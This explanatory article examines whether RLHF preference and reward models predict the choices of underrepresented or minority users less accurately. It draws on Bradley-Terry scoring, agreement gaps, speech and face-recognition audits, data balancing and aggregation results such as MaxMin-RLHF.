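# Whether Learned Preference Models Serve Underrepresented Users Less Accurately Than Majority Users

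## What preference models are and what it means to be underrepresented

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two options a person would choose, such as two chatbot answers, two generated pictures or two songs. Companies that build AI assistants and image generators use these predictions to steer their systems towards output people like, and recommender systems use similar predictions to rank films and products. Preference models learn from records of past choices, so they may predict some people's choices better than others'. Researchers have asked whether the models are less accurate for people who supplied few of those records, or whose tastes few others share.

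The best-known use of preference models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

### From comparisons to scores

Preference models are trained on comparisons, each of which records a person choosing between options, usually two. Lambert describes several ways of collecting them. A paid labeler chats with a model and picks the better of two candidate answers. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request, and the company trains on which one the user selects. Labelers often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers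 commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B before training. The chosen answer is not necessarily good, because when both answers are wrong, the less wrong one is still recorded as preferred.

Professional workforces produce these comparisons for the most popular language models, and even a smaller contract with a data vendor can cost about half a million dollars. Many newer teams use another AI model's judgments instead of human data. The leading developers do not disclose how they mix the two, so outsiders know little about whose choices the best-known systems were trained on.

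To build a preference model from comparisons, developers usually add a small final layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single number, or score, for a given request and answer. This kind of preference model is called a reward model, and the score is called the reward.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score s_A and answer B has score s_B, then

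P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 2 gives 88 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Lambert points out that only the difference matters. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would give the same 73 percent, so a score on its own does not measure how good an answer is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by tests such as its accuracy on comparisons held out of training.

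Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score was 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 if it was 1 lower. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. The strength of this adjustment equals the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The standard set-up gives every comparison the same weight, regardless of who made it.

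The formula has no term for the person choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, "no annotator effects", and adds that real data often violate those assumptions. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls it preference uniformity and notes that developers often assume it even when they know which user made each choice. A score difference of 1 fits a group in which everyone picks A 73 percent of the time just as well as one in which 73 people out of 100 always pick A and the other 27 never do.

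A personalised preference model also takes information about the user as input, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. This information can be as little as a user number, or it can be a written profile or a handful of the user's earlier choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of doing this. The simplest is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's data alone.

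Developers use these scores in several ways. In standard RLHF, the assistant writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes several answers to each request, and developers train it further on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling involves no further training. The system generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that reward models for images have the same uses and also help developers choose training images. In each case, if a reward model scores an answer lower than some users would, those users will tend to see less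 of what they wanted.

### Agreement rate and agreement gap

The agreement rate measures how well a preference model predicts a person's choices. It is the share of the person's comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the option the person chose. This is also called accuracy, but "agreement" is the more careful term because there is no answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are judgments made under particular instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

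The same count works for a subgroup, a set of users who share a demographic trait, a language variety or a pattern of tastes. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, break each ranking into pairs, so a user who ranks four answers to one prompt supplies six comparisons. They pool all comparisons from the subgroup's members and calculate the share that the model gets right. The agreement gap is the difference between two subgroups' shares. If a model matches 700 of 1,000 choices by users under 35 and 650 of 1,000 by users over 55, the gap is five percentage points. For a trait that divides people into many groups, such as religion, the paper reports the largest gap between any two groups.

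Pooling all of a subgroup's comparisons gives more weight to users who made more of them. Suppose one person made 900 comparisons, of which the model predicts 80 percent correctly, while ten others made 10 each, of which it predicts 60 percent correctly. The pooled agreement rate is 78 percent, but the average across people is 62 percent. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) computes an error for each user, averages those errors, and also looks at the worst-served user. The per-person average is a safer measure of who gets left out, although it becomes noisy when people have made only ten choices each.

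Random guessing would give an agreement rate of 50 percent, and the practical maximum is well below 100 percent because people also disagree with one another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study in which labelers compared summaries, labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. The researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs, and on about 95 percent when they discussed them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 73 percent agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77 percent among a separate set. An agreement rate of 70 percent may therefore be respectable, and a gap of five points is larger than it sounds, because it is about a fifth of the distance from random guessing to the level at which those labelers agreed.

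The gap is a difference in how accurately a model predicts different users' choices, whereas another kind of bias in reward models concerns what the models favour. *Bias at the End of the Score* found that the race and gender of the people shown in a picture predict the score that image reward models give it. A model with this bias could still agree equally well with every subgroup of users if they all shared the bias. Gowaikar and colleagues draw the distinction in terms of fairness. They expect preferences to vary across groups and ask that the model capture each user's preferences about equally well.

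### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Writers use "underrepresented" and "minority" loosely. Dong and colleagues define a minority user as someone whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time, regardless of how much data that person supplied. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on training fairer personalised reward models, contrasts a majority group that dominates the training data with "low-support" users, whose preference patterns have little backing in that data. Li, Fang and colleagues mean demographic groups, and blame uneven recruitment of labelers. The terms cover at least three separate conditions: a group may supply few comparisons, it may prefer different things from other users, or the data may not record who belongs to it. Strictly, only a group that supplies few comparisons is underrepresented.

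An office canteen can have any one of these without the others. Suppose it serves two soups a day, asks diners to write on a slip which one they prefer, and plans its menu from the slips.

The night cleaners seldom eat at the canteen and hand in 20 signed slips out of 1,000. Because they like the same soups as everybody else, the canteen predicts their choices well from the day staff's choices, despite having very little data on the cleaners themselves.

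Now suppose half the staff are vegetarians. They hand in half the slips, all signed, and always pick the lentil soup over the chicken broth. The canteen has plenty of data on them and knows who submitted each slip, but no single ranking of soups will suit both halves of the staff.

In a third canteen, the cleaners eat as often as anyone and have the same tastes, but the slips are anonymous, so nobody can tell which ones are theirs. The missing names don't make the predictions or the menu worse. But if the cleaners' tastes ever drifted away from everyone else's, the manager would have no way to find out.

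Real datasets show the same separation. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. But Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, so people who speak no English supplied no comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) pairs PRISM with Community Alignment, a similar dataset that also includes extensive information about its users. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that many of the datasets most used in RLHF do not identify users at all.

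Gowaikar and colleagues used Jester, a collection of ratings of 100 jokes, to study people with different tastes but equal amounts of data. They kept only participants who had rated all 100 jokes, then selected the 1,000 whose ratings were most diverse.

Dong and colleagues found that some simulated users disagreed with the majority far more often than real users did. The real users were the five annotators who had contributed the most to a set of Reddit summary comparisons. The majority vote matched each one's choices 81 to 87 percent of the time, so none of them is a minority user by the paper's definition. The simulated users were eight existing reward models, each standing in for a person, and the majority vote matched their choices 33 to 93 percent of the time. Some real people may also disagree with the majority that often, but a simulation cannot establish how common this is.

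Outside such simple cases, the conditions tend to occur together. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sample skews White, Western and educated. When Li, Fang and colleagues analysed what PRISM's participants said they wanted from a language model, the groups that diverged most included Black and African participants, people living in Africa and followers of folk religions. A low agreement rate for one of these groups could reflect too little data, different tastes or both. Collecting more comparisons should help where data are scarce, but might do little where one set of scores has to serve people who want opposite things.

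Researchers hold four views on whether preference models serve underrepresented users less accurately. Some expect models to predict small groups' preferences less accurately because those groups supply fewer examples. Others argue that a single shared model favors majority preferences however much data it has. Others doubt that demographic groups explain much of what people prefer, and still others hold that a model can learn each user's preferences from a few examples. They disagree about whether anyone can measure a gap when there is no correct answer, how large the gaps are and what causes them, whether a few examples are enough for people with unusual tastes, and which users would be served less well if developers closed a gap.

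## The view that small groups are predicted worse because they supply fewer examples

A reward model is a kind of classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It sorts pairs of answers by whether the person chose A or B. The Bradley-Terry formula is the logistic formula statisticians have long used for yes-or-no predictions. Researchers have repeatedly found classifiers that work worse for some groups than for others, and have often traced this to a shortage of training examples.

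One can expect preference models to repeat this pattern without a special theory of preferences, because developers train them as they train other classifiers, often on data that come mainly from some kinds of people. A single overall accuracy figure can hide how accurate the models are for everyone else. Li, Fang and colleagues reason this way when they blame demographic gaps on uneven recruitment of labelers. On this view, one should expect a gap by default, and anyone who thinks preference models avoid it should explain why.

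### What happened in face analysis and speech recognition

The best-known case is face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They built a new test set because lighter-skinned people made up 80 and 86 percent of the two existing sets they examined. The new set used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. In spring 2017, the programs had the following error rates, in percent:

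| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 88 to 94 percent, so these differences were hard to see in the overall figures. The European photographs tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African members alone. In that group, Microsoft's program misclassified 24 percent of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The companies did not say what data they had trained on, so the audit could not establish that too few examples caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

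Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) came closer to identifying a cause in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through transcription services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using 2,141 short clips from each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The usual measure of accuracy, the word error rate, is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and the gap was large for every service. If a transcript with at least half its words wrong is useless, 23 percent of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers'.

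Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because the services' vocabularies covered at least 98 percent of the words that either group used. The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which points to the part of the system that interprets sound. The exception was Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used relatively few features of African American Vernacular English and had a median error rate of 20 percent, close to the 18 and 15 percent at the two sites with white speakers. The services apparently had trouble with particular pronunciations, and Koenecke and colleagues recommended training on more varied speech.

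Speech recognition has since become much more accurate, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely downloadable models on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of prompted speech from US speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5 percent of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.8 percent of white speakers'. The Black-white difference was too small to distinguish from chance in only one model, Whisper-large-v3 (10.2 against 9.4 percent). *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) tested speech models after removing parts of them to make them more efficient. It also found the highest error for Black speakers at every model size and every depth of pruning.

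These error rates are not comparable with those from 2020, since short prompted utterances are easier to transcribe than interviews. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates from 28.5 to 56.4 percent for five open systems on conversational African American English. The smallest system, a version of Whisper, had the lowest error rate, which the paper links to its much larger and more diverse training data. This fits the view well, although the systems also differ in other ways. For commercial services, the evidence is older. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers, based on tests run in 2022 with only four speakers per group.

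Some gaps in such data arise from who happened to take part. In Fair-Speech, error rates are far higher for men than for women, and higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for other adults. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) compared only speakers who were alike in every recorded trait but one. The age and gender gaps disappeared, but the Black-white gap remained in all three systems they tested.

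Being small does not seem to be enough for a group to be served badly. In the same dataset, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 3.3 percent for Asian speakers and 3.7 percent for Pacific Islanders, well below the 9.4 percent for white speakers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly who speaks in Whisper's training data, but it would be surprising if Pacific Islanders outnumbered white Americans in it.

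*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts a 2019 follow-up which found that the companies in the original face-analysis audit had updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Papers from 2025 such as *Fairness Without Labels* still quote the 34.7 percent figure, which describes software from 2017 and is not a current measurement. Face datasets have changed less than the programs. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a skin-tone classifier to audit widely used datasets on a ten-step scale, and found that none had a substantial presence of the five darkest tones, even among those built for testing fairness.

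### Why fewer examples can mean worse predictions

Training minimises the average penalty, or loss, over all examples. If a majority supplies 95 percent of the comparisons and a minority 5 percent, the quantity to minimise is

average loss = 0.95 × (majority's loss) + 0.05 × (minority's loss)

A change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.01 therefore reduces the average loss as long as it raises the minority's loss by less than 0.19. Where the two groups' preferences conflict, the majority's data have 19 times as much weight.

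Average accuracy hides the result in the same way. Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time for 95 percent of users and 60 percent of the time for the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60, or 95.15 percent. A developer who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect that one user in twenty gets predictions little better than coin flips.

Sampling error is a separate problem, and it depends on how many examples a group supplies rather than on its share of the data. An estimate's typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose half the people in each group prefer the shorter of two answers, and a developer estimates that proportion from 9,500 majority comparisons and 500 minority ones. The typical error is about 0.5 percentage points for the majority and 2.2 for the minority. Halving the minority's error would take four times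 as many comparisons. The square-root rule is only a rough guide for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, but more examples still reduce the error.

The conflict between groups often persists even when a large network fits every training example. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) explains why. One of its datasets consists of 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. About 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men, or 1,387 men. A network can classify every training photograph correctly by treating a feminine appearance as a sign of blond hair and memorising the blond men one by one, but it then fails on blond men it has not seen before. Idrissi and colleagues trained some networks that classified every training example from the worst-served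 group correctly but did worse on new examples from that group.

Supplying few examples does little harm when a small group resembles the large one, as the night cleaners in the canteen example did. So the argument must also assume that the small group differs from the majority in some way the model has to learn from the group's own examples. In speech recognition, pronunciation is the obvious candidate. Similar pronunciation would explain why Rochester's Black speakers did about as well as white speakers, and perhaps why some small groups in Fair-Speech have no disadvantage. Whether the assumption holds for preference models is still an open question, and testing it means varying how much data a group supplies while holding its tastes fixed.

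### Users who leave

A small group can also become smaller. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues made this argument in 2018, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They considered a service that keeps retraining on data from its current users. The size of each group in the next round is

next size = current size × share who stay + newcomers

and people are more likely to stay if the model works well for them. A group with worse predictions loses more of its members, so it supplies less of the next round's data, and its predictions get worse again. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that even a model that starts out fair can become unfair this way.

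Suppose the share of each group that stays each round equals the model's accuracy for that group, again 97 percent for the majority and 60 percent for the minority. If 950 majority and 50 minority users start and no one joins, about 867 and 11 remain after three rounds. The minority's share of users falls from 5 to 1.2 percent, even if the model gets no worse for them. Average accuracy rises from 95.2 to 96.5 percent because many of the users the model predicted badly have left. If newcomers keep arriving in the original ratio of 95 to 5, the minority's share still falls, though more slowly, and eventually settles at about 0.4 percent.

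How much data a preference model loses when dissatisfied users leave depends on who supplies its comparisons. A Midjourney customer who quits stops supplying data, but paid labelers keep working whether or not the finished assistant suits them. Dissatisfied users may also stay if they have no alternative.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require knowing who belongs to which group. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022), the method minimises the loss only on examples whose loss exceeds a threshold, on the theory that these will include badly served users. Lokhande and colleagues object that this discards much of the data and can lower overall accuracy. Preference data would add another difficulty, because a careless click produces a high loss just as an unusual taste does.

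### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest measure of a disparity is the accuracy gap, which for preference models is the agreement gap. It does not show how accurate the predictions are overall, and it depends on whether one subtracts or divides. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, an older model, Wav2Vec2-large, had error rates of 41.6 percent for Black speakers and 26.3 percent for white speakers, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 1.6. The newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a difference of under 6 points but a ratio of 3. It therefore looks fairer than the older model by difference but less fair by ratio, though Black speakers are plainly better off with it. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rate alongside any measure of the gap.

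Worst-group accuracy avoids that problem, because a model can't improve on it by getting worse for everybody else. But it doesn't measure how well the other groups do, and it depends on how finely researchers divide the users. Herron and colleagues split Fair-Speech's speakers by several traits at once and found that Whisper's worst group was a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians as a whole did much better than Black speakers. With enough small groups, one will do badly by chance.

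Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which limits audits as well as models. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a ten-point difference in word error rate takes about 35 speakers in each group, given typical variation between people. A five-point difference would take four times as many, about 140. Recording each speaker for longer helps only a little, because the differences between speakers remain. Audits of preference models have the same limit, so a thousand comparisons from five people are still weak evidence about their group.

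Equalised odds is a stricter standard, designed for decisions in which the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A program that flags loan applicants as likely to default satisfies it if the program correctly flags the same share of defaulters in every group and wrongly flags the same share of people who would have repaid. The program can be equally accurate for two groups and still fail this test, for example if its mistakes are mostly false alarms in one group and mostly missed defaults in the other. Equalised odds does not measure how well the program performs overall, so a program that is equally bad for every group passes.

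For pairwise comparisons, equalised odds usually adds nothing to a check for equal agreement rates. Which answer is labelled A is arbitrary, and swapping the labels turns one kind of error into the other, so if the order is random, equalised odds only requires equal agreement rates across groups. It is informative when the two answers differ in kind. For example, if one answer is a refusal and the other is not, it matters whether the model wrongly predicts that users chose the refusal more often for one group than for another.

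A model is calibrated within groups when its probabilities match how often people in each group choose each answer. For example, when it gives answer A a 73 percent chance, people in every group should pick A 73 percent of the time. A model can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a minority. If 5 percent of users pick A 40 percent of the time and everyone else picks it 74.7 percent of the time, the overall figure is still 73 percent. Even a model that is calibrated within groups may not make useful predictions. If the order of the options is random, a model that always answers "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated for every group but can't predict anyone's choices.

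### Balancing the data

If unbalanced data cause the problem, the obvious fix is to balance them. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on four standard datasets, two of images and two of text. They defined a group as a combination of a correct answer and another trait, such as blond men. In one method, they discarded examples at random until all groups were the same size. In the other, they kept every example but drew from each group equally often during training.

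Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5 percent, averaged over the four datasets. Discarding examples raised it to 78.8 percent, and drawing equally from each group raised it to 78.4. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a more elaborate method that keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss, reached 80.5 percent. Most of its lead came from MultiNLI, a dataset in which the model judges how two sentences relate. It scored 78.0 percent there, against 69.6 for the better balancing method. Idrissi and colleagues think the misleading cue in MultiNLI, the presence of words like "never", appears in too few examples to justify the data that balancing sacrifices.

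The result for the celebrity photographs complicates the argument from sample size. Cutting every group down to 1,387 pictures discards more than 96 percent of the dataset and adds no pictures of blond men, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7 to 85.6 percent. So at least part of the original gap came from the proportions in the data, and collecting more data in the same proportions might not have closed it. Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data".

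Their other main finding is that group labels, which record the group each example belongs to, matter more for choosing a model than for training it. The best method that trained without them reached 76.2 percent worst-group accuracy, about four points below the best method that trained with them. But all these scores came from trying many versions of each model and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

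That part has held up in at least one later study, *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023), which compared models chosen with and without group labels. On a small dataset of online comments, ordinary training scored 67.4 percent on the worst group when the model was chosen with group labels and 51.6 percent when it was chosen without them. The difference was smaller on a dataset of bird pictures, 85.4 against 80.1 percent. This would be encouraging for developers of preference models, because labelling a modest test set is much cheaper than labelling all the training data. Whether balancing would also work on preferences is a separate question.

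### Correct answers and known groups

Researchers who study classifiers assume that each example has a correct label. Koenecke and colleagues could count errors because people had transcribed the interviews, and a Black speaker and a white speaker who say the same sentence should get the same transcript. This assumption can fail even in classification. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, and they acknowledged that two categories leave out transgender identities. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports that commercial programs do worse on transgender people and cannot classify non-binary people, and argues that people should determine their own gender. Preferences have no correct label. More examples from a smaller group would therefore reveal its preferences more precisely, but they would not settle which answer a shared model should score higher.

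The other assumption is that someone knows which group each person belongs to. Balancing by group, measuring worst-group accuracy and choosing between models all require this information, which is a problem for the many RLHF datasets with anonymous users. Lokhande and colleagues point out that people may withhold their race or gender for privacy, and that some groups go unlabelled because nobody has recognised them as groups. They developed a method for data in which only some examples have group labels, and deliberately avoided guessing the missing ones. Guessing can misdescribe people or reveal what they chose to keep private.

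## The view that one shared model sides with the majority however much data it has

A reward model gives each answer one score, so when two groups of users want opposite answers to the same request, it can rank only one group's choice first. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the new ones contain the same conflict. Researchers who hold this view blame aggregation, which means training one shared model on everyone's comparisons as if they came from a single person. They think the model typically fails groups that supplied plenty of data but disagree with the majority, rather than groups that supplied little data.

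### An example with two groups

Suppose group A supplies 80 percent of the comparisons and group B supplies 20 percent. On one pair of answers, everyone in A prefers the first and everyone in B prefers the second. People misread and misclick, so each person states their true preference nine times in ten. The share of comparisons that favour the first answer is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model with plenty of data will score the first answer about 1.05 higher than the second, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 74 percent probability that a user chooses the first. It therefore predicts the first answer for every user, which is right 90 percent of the time for group A and 10 percent for group B. No shared model can be more accurate overall, since the only alternative is to predict the second answer for everyone, which would be right 26 percent of the time. A personalised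 model given each user's group would be right 90 percent of the time for both groups.

More data makes the 74 percent estimate more precise but leaves B's agreement rate at 10 percent. Recruiting more people from B doesn't help until they supply more than half of the comparisons. If B supplies 49 percent, the first answer is still preferred in 50.8 percent of comparisons. At 51 percent, the prediction flips and A's agreement rate drops to 10 percent. Balancing the data worked well for the photographs of blond men, but here it would mostly determine which group has the low agreement rate.

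Real groups presumably agree about many things. Suppose A and B want opposite answers on a fraction d of pairs and the same answer on the rest. A's agreement rate is 90 percent throughout, while B's is 90 percent on the shared pairs and 10 percent on the disputed ones:

B's agreement rate = 0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.9 − 0.8d

agreement gap = 0.8d

The 0.8 in this formula is 0.9 minus 0.1. It is a coincidence that A also supplies 80 percent of the data, and the gap would be the same if B supplied 40 percent or 1 percent. The gap is 8 points if the groups disagree on one pair in ten, 20 points if they disagree on one in four, and zero if they never disagree.

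The formula assumes that data are unlimited, that the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores, that everyone within a group has the same preferences, and that nothing in the request reveals the user's group. With limited data, B would probably do worse still, for the reasons in the previous section. The last assumption is often false. The request is part of a reward model's input, so if Polish speakers like shorter answers, the model can learn to score short answers higher when the request is in Polish.

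The example also assumes that both groups are equally consistent. Suppose instead that A's members hardly care and state their true preference only 60 percent of the time, while B's do so 95 percent of the time. The first answer then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 49 percent of comparisons, so the shared model ranks the minority's answer higher. Unequal consistency can also produce a gap in accuracy between groups with identical tastes, because people who answer more erratically are harder to predict.

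### More than two answers

The claim that a shared model sides with the majority is exactly right only when two answers are considered alone. With three or more answers, one set of scores has to fit all the pairs at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often, on average, people prefer them to each of the others.

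Suppose 60 percent of users rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the other answers 60 percent of the time. Y beats X only 40 percent of the time but always beats Z, for an average of 70 percent. The model therefore ranks the answers Y, X, Z, although most users prefer X to Y. This ranking matches two of each group's three pairwise preferences, so there is no agreement gap. With an 80/20 split, the model ranks X first and matches all three of the majority's preferences but only one of the minority's. A sizeable minority can therefore do quite well if the majority finds its favourite acceptable, but a small one usually can't.

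Comparisons also do not record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but may leave poorer students unable to afford college. An agreement rate would count both effects equally. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs an extreme case in which nearly everyone is indifferent, so the recorded choices look like coin flips even though one option is better on average.

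### What the proofs establish

Li and colleagues, who gave the preference uniformity assumption its name, proved that it misdescribes the minority more than the majority. In the 80/20 example, the shared model gives the first answer a 74 percent chance. That is 16 points from the true figure for A, which is 90 percent, and 64 points from the true figure for B, which is 10 percent. In general, if the majority supplies a share w of the data,

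error for the majority = (1 − w) × difference between the groups

error for the minority = w × difference between the groups

where the difference is between the probabilities that each group picks the first answer. If A grew to 95 percent of the data, its error would fall to 4 points and B's would rise to 76. These are errors in the predicted probability. B's agreement rate on the disputed pair would still be 10 percent, because the model was already predicting the wrong answer. The size of the error can matter all the same when developers train an assistant on the scores, since a larger lead for A's answer gives the assistant more reason to produce it.

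Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, extended the argument to any number of groups and called the outcome an impossibility result. They too assume unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part. Their lower bound for a group is

reward mismatch ≥ ε × (1 − η) / 4D

The mismatch is the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model and those of a model fitted to that group alone. The group's share of the data is η, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer to the model. The remaining term, ε, measures how distinctive the group is. It is how much farther the group's preferences lie from those of a chosen reference group than any other group's preferences do. For B in the 80/20 example, ε and 1 − η are both 0.8, so their product is 0.64, which matches the 64 points in the argument from Li and colleagues.

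Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a minimum loss for the group's members when developers train the assistant on the shared reward model instead of the group's own. Their printed bound contains ε(1 − η), but the steps of their proof give the square of that quantity, which is smaller. The guaranteed loss is therefore smaller than they state but still above zero.

The impossibility result is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that one reward model cannot represent every group's preferences perfectly, which is hard to dispute once the groups differ, but it does not show that the model will predict anyone's choices wrongly. If group A supplies 80 percent of the data and picks the first answer 90 percent of the time, while group B picks it 60 percent of the time, the pooled figure is 84 percent, which matches neither group. Yet the first answer is still the best prediction for both. The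 proof also defines the minority as the group whose preferences lie farthest from the others', so a large group with unusual tastes could qualify.

### Experiments with simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested what happens as one group outnumbers another. GPT-4 played all the users. For one group, it preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and for the other, answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. A single reward model trained on the mixture had the following agreement rates:

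| Ratio of the groups | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | −3.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 24.0 |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 27.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 29.6 |

Most of the drop in the smaller group's agreement rate happens between the 1:1 and 2:1 ratios. After that, the group's share of users falls from a third to an eleventh, but its agreement rate drops by only another seven points. The aggregation argument predicts roughly this pattern, since the result in the 80/20 example depends on which group is larger and not on how much larger it is. If scarce data were the main problem, we would expect a more gradual decline.

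Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall agreement falls from 68.6 percent with equal groups to 56.8 percent at a 10:1 ratio, but these figures are plain averages of the two groups. Weighted by group size, overall agreement at 10:1 would be 68.9 percent, slightly higher than with equal groups, so the average would again hide the smaller group's low agreement.

The finished assistants followed the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues used three pairs of opposed preferences and had GPT-4 compare each assistant's answers with those of the model it started from. When GPT-4 judged by the smaller group's preference, assistants trained on groups of equal size won 52 to 54 percent of the time. Those trained with a 10:1 majority won 45 to 46 percent, so the smaller group would have been slightly better off without the training. Each comparison used only 50 requests, so any one of these differences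 could be chance, but all three were in the same direction.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They took the ten labelers who had contributed the most and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. A standard shared model agreed with the seven 74.8 percent of the time and with the three 25.1 percent. These rates add up to almost 100 percent because the two groups disagree on every pair. A personalised version reached 89 percent for the majority and 94 percent for the minority, so sharing one model had lowered accuracy for the majority too. With perfectly consistent users and unlimited data, the shared model should have scored 100 percent for the majority and 0 for the minority. The actual gap was smaller because the model only partly learned the majority's rule.

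A shared model can fail one group even when the groups' wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80 percent of simulated users wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20 percent wanted short ones. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so short, positive reviews would have suited everyone. The language model GPT-2, trained on the pooled preferences, wrote positive reviews that were too long. A version trained to prioritize whichever group was worse off wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

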